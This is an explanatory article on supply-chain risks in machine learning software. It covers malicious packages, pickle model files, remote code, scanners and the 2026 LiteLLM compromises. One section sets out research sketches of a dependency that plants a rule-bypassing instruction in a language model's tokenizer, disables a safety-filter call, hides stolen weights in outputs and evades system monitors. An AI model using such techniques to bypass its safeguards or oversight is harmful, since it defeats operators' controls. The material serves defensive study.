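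The agents' Python packages were up to date because the agents mostly used `uv add`, a command that looks up the newest release and writes it into the project's file. GitHub Actions, which many projects use as their build pipeline, has no such command. Both agents wrote its version labels from memory, and the labels were out of date in all 30 runs. They typically asked for version 4 of a common component when version 7 was available. In one run, when a checking tool flagged this, DeepSeek concluded that "v7 doesn't exist" and that the message might be an attack.

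In a machine learning project, an agent may choose current packages for the training script but old components for the system that publishes it. Those old components may still have no known vulnerabilities. Sharma and colleagues built their tool to always require the newest release, which removes any protection that waiting to install it would give.

*Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making* (Singla, Çakar and colleagues, 2026) examined 117,062 dependency changes in popular GitHub repositories. When agents added or updated a package, they chose a version with a known flaw 2.46% of the time, compared with 1.64% for people. A patched version was already available for 87% of the flawed versions that agents chose and 83% of those that people chose.

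In total, the agents' changes removed 826 vulnerable versions and introduced 924, a net increase of 98. People removed 1,975 and introduced 659, a net decrease of 1,316. However, the two groups were probably doing different work. By the study's counts, people made almost ten dependency changes per pull request and agents fewer than two, which suggests that people did more of the bulk updating. Singla and colleagues treat the human figures as background, not as a controlled comparison. The small difference in the rate of bad choices is more useful than the totals, although it could also partly reflect different tasks.

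Agents also tend to install whatever an existing file lists. In *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised*, Bagmar and Saraf (2026) put a vulnerable version of a well-known package into `requirements.txt` and asked agents to set up the project. They tested ten packages three times each with nine combinations of model and agent software, and the agents installed the vulnerable version in all 270 runs. Only Claude Opus 4.8 mentioned the flaw, and always after installing the package. It did so in 28 of 30 runs with one agent program and 15 of 30 with another.

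Installing the pinned version is defensible, since the file specifies it and the project may need it, but installing it without comment is less so. On this evidence, developers are usually wrong to assume that the agent would have noticed a problem.

### Why so few teams read the code

Updating a package is often a small job. Of the 100 repairs that Liu and colleagues examined, 80 added one line and deleted one. Reading a package's code takes much more work, and a rough calculation shows why a sensible team might not do it.

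The small project from the previous section loaded 52 packages. If each package had a new release every month and a developer needed half an hour to read the changes in each release, reading the changes in a year's 624 releases would take 312 hours, or about two months of full-time work.

At the one-in-a-thousand yearly risk per package assumed earlier, the chance that at least one of the 52 becomes malicious is about 5.1%. If the clean-up would take 2,000 hours, the expected loss is 0.051 × 2,000, or about 102 hours a year. The team would spend 312 hours reading to save about 102, even if its developer caught every attack. Every number here except the 52 is an assumption, but together they would have to be off by a factor of about three before reading saved more time than it took.

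Under these assumptions, reading the code is worthwhile for a team that would lose more than about 6,100 hours to a compromise, or between three and four years of one person's work. A company with an unreleased model or customer records on the affected machine could easily lose more than that, but a student with a class project could not.

The calculation also changes if teams share the work. If 100 teams use the same 52 packages, a single set of reviews still takes 312 hours but could save the teams about 10,200 hours in total. Each team wants the reviews but would prefer another team to write them. Economists call something like this a public good, and people tend to provide too little of it when everyone decides alone.

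Having a language model do most of the reading would also help. If that left a developer three minutes of work per release, the time spent would fall to about 31 hours a year, well below the expected loss. This only works if the model catches what a careful person would.

Teams need some way to choose between packages, and download counts are easy to find. A high count shows that a package is useful and that many machines run it, but not that anybody read the code, and many downloads are automated. If each team takes the others' downloads as a sign that they have checked the code, a package can become very popular without anyone having read it.

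### Do many users make a package safe?

The usual reply is that many people watch popular open-source code. *Increased security through open source* (2008) argues that anyone can inspect the code or pay someone else to, and that different users will find different bugs. It also argues that developers have a reason to be careful because they know others can see their work. The paper cites evidence that open-source projects released patches almost twice as fast as makers of closed software.

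The number of reported vulnerabilities in a package doesn't establish how secure it is. Popular open-source packages often have more of them than obscure ones, according to studies cited in *The Popularity Hypothesis in Software Security* (2025). This could be because attackers and researchers concentrate on popular packages, because those packages are larger and contain more mistakes, or because more people read their code and find flaws. An obscure package may have no reported vulnerabilities because nobody has examined it.

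The age of flaws is a better test, because effective watching should find them early. The median age of 56.2 months counts against the argument, since the sample includes many flaws in TensorFlow and Django, which are among the most popular packages. Critical flaws did come to light sooner than others, so people may find the worst problems first.

Paying people to look for flaws also seems to matter. Of the 180 flaws mapped by Hu and colleagues, 148 came from huntr, a site that pays people to find flaws in AI software. This overstates huntr's share somewhat, because the researchers kept huntr's version whenever several databases listed the same flaw. Still, most of the flaws were not chance discoveries by ordinary users.

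Updates to popular packages are often released before all the changed code has been reviewed. *Are your dependencies code reviewed?* (Imtiaz and Williams, 2022) measured how much of the changed code had been reviewed in the project that produced it, using the latest ten updates of the 1,000 most downloaded packages in each of four registries. In 52.5% of the updates, only part of the changed code had been reviewed. Only 9.0% of the packages had full review for all the updates studied.

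That test was fairly easy to pass, because it required only review within the project, not by outsiders. Even so, more than nine in ten of these packages, which were the ones with the most users, had recently released some code without a recorded review. The data are from 2022, and practices may have improved since, particularly in the largest projects.

Users notice when a package misbehaves. When attackers put a hidden cryptocurrency miner into releases of Ultralytics, a popular image-recognition package, developers soon reported that the files on PyPI didn't match the source code. Nguyen and colleagues describe how users of other projects, including the image-generation program ComfyUI, reported the mining after detecting it in their own applications. The main discussion drew more than 150 interactions as people worked out what had happened and how to clean up. This is the best argument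 for relying on many users to spot problems, and their reports probably shortened the attack. But many of those users detected the malicious code only after it had run on their own machines.

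## How can one bad package take control of a pipeline?

An attacker who wants to take over a pipeline through a package has to get the package installed, get its code to run, and find something on the machine worth stealing or changing. Installation is usually the hard part. Once installed, a Python package can start its own code in several ways.

### Getting the package installed

Attackers can publish a new package and promote it, give a package a name that is easily confused with another's, or plant code in a package that people already use, according to *On the Feasibility of Cross-Language Detection of Malicious Packages* (2023). Planting code gives attackers the most opportunities. In *Machine learning models have a supply chain problem*, Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues mark eight points of attack between a developer's source code and a user's program, including the source repository,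 the build process, the registry and the project's own dependencies.

Without any stolen access, an attacker can register a lookalike package, whose name is one typo away from a popular one or sounds like an official add-on. PyPI blocks the closest imitations, and someone still has to make a mistake or follow bad advice to install the package, so a typical lookalike probably reaches few machines. PyPI reports that most of the malware it sees consists of lookalikes and other new packages whose publishers hope to persuade people to install them.

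An attacker with a stolen publishing credential can reach far more people, because existing users receive the malicious release without making any mistake. PyPI estimates that 40% to 50% of LiteLLM installs fetched the newest release when attackers compromised the package in March 2026. Two-factor login gives limited protection against this theft, since a stolen token can stand in for a login the owner has already completed. Many tokens also stay valid until someone cancels them, so a thief can wait before using one.

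Some attackers take over the build pipeline because it already has permission to publish. Many projects have automated steps that start whenever a stranger proposes a change. If one of those steps pastes the proposal's title into a command, the stranger can hide another command in the title. PyPI says attackers have done this with titles and branch names. Akamai reports that attackers stole a token from the security scanner Trivy through a misconfigured workflow of this general type. Attackers can also use the components that a build pipeline downloads. Projects often request these by a label such as "v4", and anyone who controls the component can move that label to different code.

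An attacker with enough access can point a package's release system to malicious code. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) describes how an intruder with stolen GitHub tokens pointed LiteLLM's release system at a malicious repository, then used one token to start the release and another to approve it. *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격* (PyTorchKR, 2026) notes that the official pipeline signed the result. A user who checked only where the file came from would therefore have found nothing wrong.

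Attackers can also avoid theft by proposing a change that looks useful and waiting for a maintainer to accept it. This is slow, and a reviewer may question the change. It works best for small changes with an innocent explanation, such as those Gao and colleagues describe in the attack on models below.

### Getting the code to run

Packages on PyPI come in two forms. A source package contains code and instructions for building it, usually in a file called `setup.py`, while a wheel is a prebuilt archive that pip only has to unpack. Pip runs the build instructions in a source package during installation, and they can contain any code the publisher likes. Uninstalling the package afterward does not undo what that code has done.

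Attackers have often relied on code that runs when a package is installed. *An Empirical Study of Malicious Code In PyPI Ecosystem* (2023) examined 846 malicious packages. Of these, 580 (68.6%) ran their malicious code during installation, 161 (19%) when a program imported them, and 105 (12.4%) only when a program called the infected function. Most of the packages came only as source, which an installation attack requires. *Unveiling Malicious Logic* (2025) found a similar pattern in 370 Python packages, with 155 instances of installation-time code and 25 of import-time code.

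When malicious code runs seems to depend on the installer's design. *Backstabber's Knife Collection* (2020), which covered several languages, found that 56% of malicious packages ran their malicious code during installation. None of the Ruby packages did, because Ruby's installer has no step that would run it. In one npm package, the malicious code ran only when somebody ran the package's tests, and it could delete every file on the machine.

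These counts probably consist mostly of packages that were malicious from their first upload. Large machine learning packages usually reach users as wheels, so an attacker who plants code in one may need another way to start it. The simplest is to put the code in `__init__.py`, which Python runs when a program imports the package. An attacker can also hide code in an ordinary function. *Killing Two Birds with One Stone* (2023) calls this the largest attack surface because any function will do, but the code then runs only when a program calls that function.

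A package can also run code even if no one imports it. Each time Python starts, it reads files ending in `.pth` in the folder where pip puts packages. These files normally list extra folders to search for code, but Python also executes any line in them that begins with `import`. According to Python's *site* documentation, this happens whether or not the program uses the package. At startup, Python also tries to load a module named `sitecustomize`, which administrators use for local settings.

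Wheels can carry startup files as easily as source packages can, according to *Why Installing a Python Package Can Run Code* (Python Developer Tooling Handbook). The malicious LiteLLM release of October 2026 used both a `.pth` file and `sitecustomize` (Singh, 2026, *Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor*). Its code ran even in programs that never imported LiteLLM.

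Pip is a Python program, so running it can trigger a startup file too. That is probably why PyTorchKR tells affected users to delete the malicious files before using pip to install a clean version.

Python's developers are restricting startup code. *PEP 829* (Warsaw, 2026), a design proposal that Python's Steering Council has accepted, replaces the free-form `import` lines with a new type of file ending in `.start`. Each entry can only name a function inside an installed package. Python 3.15 introduces these files, and versions from 3.18 onwards will ignore the old lines. The change should make startup code easier for reviewers to spot and read, but a malicious package can still name a malicious function to run at startup.

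The Python developer ffy00 (2026) argues in *Development log* that even abolishing startup files would not achieve much, because a malicious package already on disk can hijack the import of a common library, such as NumPy, and run when a program loads that library. On this view, a team should consider the whole environment compromised as soon as it has installed a malicious package.

Which machines are exposed also depends on when the package's code runs. Many teams install packages once on a build server, save the result as a container image, and run copies of the image on their training machines. Code that runs only during installation can steal the build server's passwords but can't reach the training data. Code that runs on import, or when Python starts, is copied with the image and can run on every machine that uses it.

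### What the code can reach

Malicious code in the email project could open everything the training script can open, including the key to the company's cloud storage.

Keys are often more valuable to a thief than the files stored with them because they give access to other machines. With a cloud key, a thief may be able to copy the company's other datasets or run expensive computers at the company's expense. *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain* reports that the malicious LiteLLM releases of March 2026 collected cloud credentials, database passwords and the SSH keys that people use to log in to other computers. They also took secrets from Kubernetes, a system that runs containers across many machines.

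Keys for model services let a program send requests to a hosted language model and charge them to an account. A LiteLLM server can hold keys for many providers in one database, so one compromised server can expose them all. Endor Labs' *LiteLLM 1.107.0 Compromised* says the October release stole these stored keys. According to Wang, the intruder in LiteLLM's own systems also looked mainly for such keys.

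Malicious code can usually change files as well as copy them. In the email project, it could relabel some of the complaints before training, or replace the finished weights (the numbers a model learns in training) just before the team deploys the model. The job would still finish without an error, and the team might notice only a slightly worse model.

An attack can spread if the attacker steals credentials for publishing other packages. If an infected machine belongs to a package maintainer, the attacker may find a PyPI or GitHub token there and use it to plant the same code in that maintainer's package. That package then infects more machines, some of which hold more tokens. PyPI describes this as a cycle that continues as long as it keeps producing credentials. Datadog therefore advises teams to treat every credential on a machine that installed a malicious LiteLLM release as compromised.

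### Why Python does not keep packages apart

An operating system runs each program as a process, with memory that other processes normally cannot access. When a Python program imports a package, the package's code runs inside the program's process, so a progress bar package has the same access to memory as PyTorch.

A library can overwrite the rest of a program's memory in C as well as in Python. But in Python, code can look up functions and variables by name and replace them while the program is running, so interference takes a few readable lines and no knowledge of memory layout.

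According to *PEP 578* (Dower, 2018), developers have tried many times to build a sandbox (a restricted area for untrusted code) inside the standard version of Python, and every attempt has failed. Sandboxing is difficult because Python needs the dangerous features for normal work. For example, a sandbox might forbid code from turning text into new instructions, but Python does this when it imports a module from source. If the sandbox allows the feature for imports, hostile code can use it indirectly.

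Dower's proposal therefore added audit hooks, which notify a monitoring program when certain events occur inside Python. They can record suspicious behaviour and sometimes stop it, but they do not confine a package. A later change to Python's documentation, *gh-87604* (2022), warns that malicious code can easily disable or bypass hooks added from Python code.

Researchers have also built a prototype, *Pyronia* (2019), that sets limits inside a single process. It aims to give each library in a Python program access to only the device resources that library needs, without changes to the application. Pyronia was designed for small connected devices, and standard Python offers nothing similar.

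### Weakening a model through a dependency

Gao and colleagues use this lack of separation to attack the model instead of the machine. Their target is a company that runs a model in Python. The company already watches for suspicious system calls (requests from a program to the operating system, for example to open a file or start another program), unexpected network traffic, and users who appear to be copying its model through repeated queries.

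The attacker knows which packages the service uses and can contribute code to one of them. Gao and colleagues assume the package's maintainers have no particular security training. They also limit the attacker to code that makes no sensitive system calls and causes no unusual traffic.

In the basic attack, a dependency changes the main program's variables. This works because Python normally keeps one shared copy of each imported module. In the simplest demonstration, the dependency loads PyTorch and changes its stored value of pi to 3.0. When the main program later imports PyTorch, it gets the altered copy and prints 3.0. If PyTorch is not installed, the dependency skips the change without raising an error.

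A dependency can also change a function's local variables if that function calls it. Python records which function called which, and the dependency can follow that record back to its caller. In the demonstration, the caller never passes its one-word list to the dependency, but the list has two words when the call returns.

When Gao and colleagues wrote their demonstration, an attacker needed an extra, undocumented command to change text and numbers. In Python 3.13 that command does nothing and is no longer needed, because changes made through the documented interface take effect immediately. *PEP 667* (Shannon and Gao, 2021; a different Gao) proposed this mainly so that debuggers would work reliably.

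Gao and colleagues then sketch what an attacker could do with this access:

- **A hidden trigger for an image model.** The dependency replaces the function that produces the model's answers. The new function behaves normally unless a few chosen pixels have secret values, in which case it returns the attacker's answer. A conventional backdoor usually requires tampering with training, but here the model file doesn't change, so comparing its checksum with an approved copy would show no difference.
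- **A hidden instruction for a language model.** The dependency replaces the tokenizer, which splits text into the pieces a model reads, with one that first adds a sentence to each input. The sentence tells the model that it may ignore its rules if the user mentions a secret word. Filters that check the user's text before it reaches the tokenizer never see the addition.
- **Unsafe image shrinking.** A service may shrink images by averaging neighbouring pixels, which uses all of them. The dependency switches it to a method that keeps some pixels and discards the rest. If the service shrinks an image from 1,024 to 256 pixels on each side, the unsafe method keeps one pixel in 16. An attacker who alters only those pixels can submit an image that looks like one thing to a person and another to the model.
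- **Stealing the weights.** The altered function finds the weights in memory and hides them in the model's ordinary answers whenever the attacker sends a secret trigger.
- **Disabling a safety filter.** Some services send each prompt to a separate checker that looks for attempts to break the model's rules. The dependency alters the package that sends the request, and either drops it or substitutes a harmless prompt. Encryption doesn't help because the change happens before the request is encrypted.
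- **Blinding a defence against copying.** The dependency distorts the scores that the service uses to recognise suspicious queries.

The weight-stealing sketch has the only measurement of how much data an attack could carry. A colour image of 256 by 256 pixels contains 3 × 256 × 256 = 196,608 colour values. Changing the lowest bit of each is invisible, so one image can hide 196,608 bits, or 24 kilobytes. A model with a billion two-byte weights takes up two gigabytes, so the attacker would need about 81,000 images to extract it. A limit on requests would slow this down, and saving the images in a format such as JPEG, which discards fine detail, would probably destroy the hidden data. A language model could return its weights as plain text, though the attacker would still have to request a lot of it.

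The defence against copying depends on the difference between a model's two highest scores. People who want to copy a model learn most from inputs it finds hard to classify, so the service flags users who send many inputs with nearly equal top scores. The altered function divides every score except the highest by a number k, then raises the highest so that the total is still 1. If the true gap between the top two is m, the service sees a gap of:

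1 − (1 − m)/k

Suppose the model assigns a 51% probability to an email being a complaint and 49% to it not being one, a true gap of 0.02. With k = 10, the service receives 95.1% and 4.9%, a gap of about 0.90, and has no reason to flag the query. The predicted label stays the same, but the model's apparent confidence jumps, which a team that tracks confidence scores could notice.

These examples show that the access exists, but not how well the attacks would work in practice. Gao and colleagues give short code sketches and report no success rates. They don't measure how often a language model would follow the added sentence, or test whether a reviewer or scanner would catch the changes. The image-trigger sketch compares five pixel positions with four values, so it could not work as printed.

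Getting the code accepted may also be harder than the threat model suggests. A progress bar that modifies PyTorch should look strange to anyone who reads the change. Gao and colleagues add a comment calling their altered scoring function a better version, which might satisfy a hurried reviewer, and they note that an attacker could hide the change in compiled code. Their claim that a few simple tricks bypass "all existing safeguards" is still too strong, because a team that pins its dependencies would not receive the new release until it chose to upgrade.

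### Why monitors miss the change

A program can change a value in its own memory without calling the operating system, so replacing a function in PyTorch produces no system call for a monitor to flag. Loading PyTorch does open files, but a machine learning service does that every time it starts.

Network monitors have a similar problem. A password thief usually has to send the passwords to an address that the service has no other reason to contact. In Gao and colleagues' weight-stealing sketch, the attacker poses as a customer and receives the stolen data in the service's answers, over the connection the service already uses.

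Python's audit hooks can detect more because they run inside the process. Dower lists an event for code that reads another function's variables, so a hook could record that version of the trick, but it would also record harmless debugging and logging tools that do the same thing. The event listed for replacing parts of a program covers classes (templates for objects) but not functions stored directly in a module, which several of the sketches change. There is also no event for code that edits Python's table of loaded modules.

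Gao and colleagues consider it impractical to check the program's memory against a trusted copy, because a dependency that can replace PyTorch's functions can also replace the function that performs the check. A separate process could inspect the memory from outside, but they think this would be too complicated. They recommend searching the source code of every dependency for attempts to alter other packages. Packages rarely do this for legitimate reasons, so the search might produce a manageable number of results.

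The monitors still work against most of the malicious packages described above, because those packages steal passwords and have to send them somewhere. Gao and colleagues' attack is so far only a demonstration. They write that real supply-chain attacks on machine learning frameworks still have the traditional aim of compromising the operating system.

### How machine learning machines differ as targets

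Much of what attackers stole through LiteLLM, such as cloud keys, database passwords and publishing tokens, could have come from any developer's machine. Computers used for machine learning often also hold other things, and OWASP's *Development-time threats* describes several differences.

Developers can often test ordinary software with invented customer records, but a model has to learn from real data, so the machines where people experiment are more likely to hold sensitive records. These machines also hold the model's weights, which may be among a company's most valuable property. Much of the outside code, including the training framework, runs on them as well as in the finished product. A company that protects its public service closely but leaves its research machines open may therefore expose both the records and the weights to a malicious package.

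OWASP offers this as guidance. The reasoning is sound, but OWASP doesn't measure how often machine learning teams keep real data on such machines or compare those teams with others, so the size of the difference is unknown.

The best-documented difference is the collection of model-service keys in one place. The LiteLLM incident in October is direct evidence that such keys are stored together on one server and that an intruder searched for them. It is less clear that this sets machine learning teams apart, because any company with a chatbot on its website may now run the same kind of server.

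There is less evidence that attackers use packages to steal training data or weights. None of the accounts of the LiteLLM attacks cited here lists weights among the stolen items. One reason may be that a large model can be hundreds of gigabytes, while a password is a few dozen characters, so a thief may prefer to take the cloud key and copy the model later from somewhere else.

Graphics chips also make these machines attractive to people who want free computing power. Attackers have used a machine learning package for this purpose, by putting a cryptocurrency miner in Ultralytics. But that is one case, and miners also run on ordinary servers.

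Sabotage could be harder to recognise in a model than in other software. If an online shop charges the wrong price, somebody can compare it with the right one. A model that sorts emails will make some mistakes even without interference, and a few more may look like bad luck or poor training data. This uncertainty would help conceal Gao and colleagues' attacks, but the researchers did not test how long a team would take to notice them.

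## Can loading a model run someone else's code?

Loading a model can run someone else's code in two common ways. Some model files contain instructions that Python carries out while loading them, and some models come with Python files that the loading library downloads and runs. Either way, the model is a dependency, even though no `requirements.txt` lists it, and its code gets the same access as an installed package.

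The developer of the email project could easily run into this. Few teams train a language model from scratch. They usually download one from a model hub, a site where people publish trained models, and fine-tune it, which means training it a little further on their own data. The largest hub, Hugging Face, hosted 2.7 million models in April 2026, according to *PickleFuzzer* (2026).

### Instructions inside the file

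Pickle is Python's built-in format for saving objects, such as a model's settings and the layers that hold its weights. A pickle file is a list of steps for rebuilding an object. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) explains that a small interpreter inside Python runs these steps in order. Most steps create something simple, like a number or a list, but others import a function by name and call it with values from the file.

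A pickle file can name a function to run during loading, which libraries use to restore objects that need special handling. But pickle itself puts no limit on which function a file can name, so an attacker can choose one that runs system commands before anyone uses the model. Researchers have warned about this since 2011, and PyTorch still uses pickle for its ordinary model files.

PyTorch also has a restricted loader, on by default since version 2.6, which rejects files that use functions outside a short approved list. Some of the files it rejects are harmless. Kellas and colleagues checked 1,426 popular Hugging Face repositories that offered models only as pickles, and 219 of them (15.4%) had at least one file that the loader would reject. Flair, a text-analysis library, turns the restriction off because its own models need functions that aren't on the list.

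PickleBall, the researchers' alternative, analyzes a library's source code to identify which functions its models need and blocks the rest. In a test with 252 harmless and 84 malicious models, it loaded 79.8% of the harmless ones, compared with 62.3% for PyTorch's loader. Both blocked every malicious model. But PickleBall loaded only 15 of 51 models from Ultralytics, so people who use those models would still be tempted to turn it off.

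### Python files beside the model

Weights are no use without code that specifies how to combine them. Transformers already contains that code for well-known designs, but a researcher with a new design has to publish the code as Python files alongside the weights. If the user sets `trust_remote_code=True`, Transformers downloads these files and runs them. PyTorch Hub, which loads models from GitHub repositories, has a similar option called `trust_repo`.

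In *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution*, Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026) searched five hubs for models with code of this kind. They found it in 36,697 of 2.1 million Hugging Face repositories (1.74%). The share was 3.2% on OpenCSG and 4.65% on ModelScope, while all 42 repositories on PyTorch Hub and OpenMMLab had it. The researchers identified the code from tags and file names, so some of these models may load without it. Even a small share can include popular models, such as DeepSeek-R1, the paper's example.

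The study found no clear sign of malware in these files. A tool that searches for known malicious patterns reported matches in 7% of the Hugging Face repositories with custom code, but 83% of those matches came from a rule that recognises a 3D graphics format. This is only mildly reassuring, because such tools detect only patterns that someone has already described.

Siddiq and colleagues also read about 600 developer discussions of these options. Many users thought that `trust_remote_code` only let the library read the model's metadata. Others confused it with the separate setting that fixes the repository's revision. Without a fixed revision, the same line of code can fetch different Python files later.

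### What safer formats leave open

Safetensors, a format Hugging Face released in 2022, stores only weights. It has no instruction for calling a function, so an attacker can't use a function call in the file to run code. A program that reads weights-only files could still contain an accidental flaw, such as the buffer overflows mentioned in *Models Are Codes* (2024), but this gives attackers much less opportunity than pickle does.

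A safetensors file contains only weights, so the code that defines the model's architecture still has to come from elsewhere. If the developer downloads a safetensors file and also sets `trust_remote_code=True`, the format does not stop the accompanying Python files from running malicious code. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) points out that users of weights-only formats must instead trust whoever supplies that code.

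Some formats try to avoid this by describing the whole model in JSON, a plain-text format for data. Digregorio and colleagues examined two of them, Keras's own format and Skops, and found six flaws that let a crafted model run code. In one, the file could name a function from outside Keras as if it were a layer, and Keras would import and call it even in "safe mode". Keras's developers then restricted which modules a file could use, but the researchers found functions inside Keras that could turn safe mode off. They also found that Keras silently ignored safe mode for an older file format. The developers have since fixed all six flaws.

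Google's security team told the researchers, "Loading untrusted models is like running untrusted code." Users seem to expect more protection from a setting with "safe" in its name. In a small survey of 53 people who had loaded or shared models, average comfort with loading a shared Keras model rose from 4.5 out of 10 with safe mode off to 7.8 with it on. The number worried about code execution fell from 44 to eight.

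An attacker can also leave the model alone and change the files around it. Arif, Lou and Zheng tested this on fifteen deployments of language and vision-language models in *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026). They changed both the wrapper, a script that puts the user's question into a template and formats the answer, and the settings file that the wrapper reads.

The altered wrapper contains an innocent-looking marker, and the settings file contains two fingerprints. At run time, the wrapper uses a secret key to calculate a fingerprint of the marker, then calculates another of its own text. If both match the settings file, the wrapper changes the model's answer before the user sees it. Otherwise it leaves the answer unchanged. Someone who inspects either file alone will see little that looks suspicious, and a checksum of the weights still matches the original.

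The attack is less practical than it sounds. The published files don't contain the secret key, so someone has to put it on the victim's machine before the switch can work. Arif and colleagues also assume that the attacker can alter answers but cannot run arbitrary code, a limit that an ordinary Python script would not have.

Harmful behaviour trained into the weights themselves is a different problem, because it needs no outside code to run.

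### How common pickle still is

Pickle is much less common among new popular models than among popular models as a whole. In March 2025, Kellas and colleagues found pickle files in 44.9% of Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) used almost the same threshold but looked only at repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026, and found pickle in 929 of 10,023 (9.3%).

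The gap between 44.9% and 9.3% is wide enough that most publishers of new models have probably moved to other formats. It doesn't measure a fall over one year, though, because the first figure includes older repositories that are still popular. The methods also differ, since Kellas and colleagues went by file extension, while Qin and colleagues checked files that had no scan result and excluded 580 that didn't need pickle.

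Pickle files are still widely used. In March 2025, repositories containing pickles had about 2.1 billion downloads a month. About 1.7 billion of those were from repositories that also offered safetensors, and the counts don't show which file people loaded. That leaves more than 400 million downloads a month from repositories with only pickles. Fine-tuning can also reintroduce pickle files. Kellas and colleagues found fine-tuned versions of Llama 4, Qwen 3 and DeepSeek-R1 whose publishers had added a pickle file of training settings, although the original developers had released the weights as safetensors.

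### How well scanners catch harmful files

Of the five hubs that Siddiq and colleagues studied, only Hugging Face had documented automatic scanning as of October 2025. A pickle scanner typically reads the instructions in a file without running them and checks the functions they name against lists of safe or dangerous ones. This works poorly when harmless models and attacks use the same function.

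Qin and colleagues tested three existing scanners and their own, DITTO, on 959 harmless and 92 malicious files.

| Scanner | Files it could read | Harmless files flagged | Malicious files missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 79.3% | 4.9% | 8.4% |
| PickleScan | 98.3% | 28.7% | 0% |
| Fickling | 98.9% | 99.5% | 1.2% |
| DITTO | 100% | 0.7% | 0% |

The last two columns count only files that the scanner could read, which makes the older tools look better than they are. ModelScan missed seven malicious files and, judging by the 8.4%, couldn't read another nine. The three older scanners all failed to read seven malicious files that were packed in a way that machine learning frameworks can open.

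DITTO simulates the loading process without carrying out the risky steps, then asks a language model whether the file's use of each suspicious function looks normal. In tests, DITTO missed 24 of the 92 malicious files with GPT-4.1-nano but made no mistakes with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. DITTO's developers also assembled the test files, so it may make more mistakes on files from other sources.

False alarms matter because malicious files are rare. If one pickle file in 1,000 is malicious, then at the rates in the table, PickleScan would flag that file and about 287 harmless ones, while DITTO would flag it and about seven harmless ones. A team using PickleScan would soon learn to ignore the warnings.

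Hugging Face also labels some harmless files "unsafe". Among the newer models, it had marked 5,840 pickle files "safe", 2,998 "caution" and 21 "unsafe". Qin and colleagues inspected all 21 by hand and found them harmless. Most were fine-tuned Ultralytics models that used a common Python function for looking up part of an object. The researchers did not check the "safe" files by hand, so this result doesn't show how many attacks the scanners missed.

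With Hugging Face's permission, Digregorio and colleagues uploaded files that exploited the flaws they had found, to test for missed attacks. Two malicious Skops files were still labelled "Safe" several weeks after the flaws became public, because none of the scanners supported that format. PickleScan recognised one malicious pickle when its name ended in `.pkl`, but reported "not a pickle" when the same file's name ended in `.skops`. Keras models with a harmless custom layer, however, were labelled "Unsafe".

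These scanners also do little to check Python files stored alongside a model, because they mainly examine saved model files. Siddiq and colleagues ran four of them on the repositories with custom code and got no findings in the code that could run during loading. A lack of findings is therefore very weak evidence that a repository's Python code is safe.

### Flagged models in other people's projects

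Warnings on a hub do not keep flagged models out of other software. Nguyen and colleagues found 3,757 flagged models in use across 5,040 GitHub repositories. These were 22.1% of the 16,977 models that the security company Protect AI had flagged by January 2026. Developers had also fine-tuned 136 of the flagged models into 419 new ones, and 1,239 apps on Hugging Face referred to at least one flagged model.

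One flagged sentiment-classification model appeared in 449 repositories. Other people had fine-tuned it into 24 more models, only four of which had switched to safetensors. Someone who downloads one of the other 20 can easily miss a scanner warning on the original model's page.

But a flagged model may be harmless. Ultralytics' YOLO11 had the most fine-tuned versions of any flagged model, and Qin and colleagues report that all three older scanners wrongly flagged a file from its repository. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that the labels come from automatic scans and that a model's name in a project's code doesn't prove that anyone loaded the model.

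They also examined how projects loaded some of these models and found 533 places where the code could trigger a flagged file-loading problem. In 261 of them, the developer had left out or disabled an available safeguard. Some of these may be harmless too, since leaving out PyTorch's setting is safe in version 2.6 or later. The 48 places where developers had set `trust_remote_code=True` are clearer, because that setting explicitly allows outside code to run.

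### Packages with a payload in a model file

In May 2025, attackers combined a malicious package with a malicious model. The security company ReversingLabs found three new packages on PyPI that posed as a software kit for Alibaba's AI labs: `aliyun-ai-labs-snippets-sdk`, `ai-labs-snippets-sdk` and `aliyun-ai-labs-sdk`. Each package's startup script loaded a PyTorch model file, and the pickle inside that file contained the code that stole information.

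OpenSSF's records for two of the packages, published as GCVE's *mal-2025-5096* (2025) and OSV's *MAL-2025-5094* (2025), show that the theft began when a program imported the package, even if the victim never chose or requested a model. The code sent away the user's name, the machine's network address and the settings file for Git, a tool for tracking changes to code. According to SC Media, it also tried to identify the organisation the machine belonged to and looked for developers connected with AliMeeting, a video-conferencing program.

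SC Media reports almost 1,600 downloads before PyPI removed the packages. Some of those were probably automated, so the number of victims may be much lower. The attackers could have put the same code directly in the startup script, which Python would run anyway. They probably used a model file because a script that loads a model looks normal in an AI kit, and a reviewer who read only the Python source would not have seen the theft.

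## What happened when widely used machine learning packages were compromised?

Most attackers who compromised a popular machine learning package wanted to steal credentials, and most of the malicious releases stayed on PyPI for less than a day. In several cases, the attackers got in with a previously stolen or leaked credential. The best-documented attacks took place in 2026, and two of them hit LiteLLM.

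### Two attacks before 2026

From December 25 to 30, 2022, people who used pip to install PyTorch's nightly test build on Linux could receive a malicious PyPI package called `torchtriton`, with the same name as a genuine dependency. When a program imported the package, it collected SSH keys and up to 1,000 files from the user's home folder and sent them out disguised as lookups of website addresses. PyTorch's stable releases did not use the package.

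In December 2024, an attacker hid commands in the names of branches on Ultralytics' GitHub repository. The project's build pipeline ran the commands and published two releases containing a cryptocurrency miner, the first of which was available for about 12 hours. After the maintainers removed both, the attacker uploaded two more directly to PyPI, using a token that was still valid.

### From Trivy to LiteLLM, March 2026

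Trivy is a free scanner that searches software for known flaws. LiteLLM's developers ran it automatically in their build pipeline, and in March 2026 a compromised copy of Trivy stole the credentials they used to publish releases.

In *Security Townhall Updates*, LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), name three mistakes that made this possible. The pipeline did not pin the scanner Trivy to a fixed version, so it could pick up a new version without anyone checking it. All the pipeline's steps shared one environment on the build service CircleCI, so Trivy ran alongside the tools that published releases. That environment also held the credentials for PyPI and two container registries, stored as long-lived settings that any program there could read, including Trivy, which did not need them.

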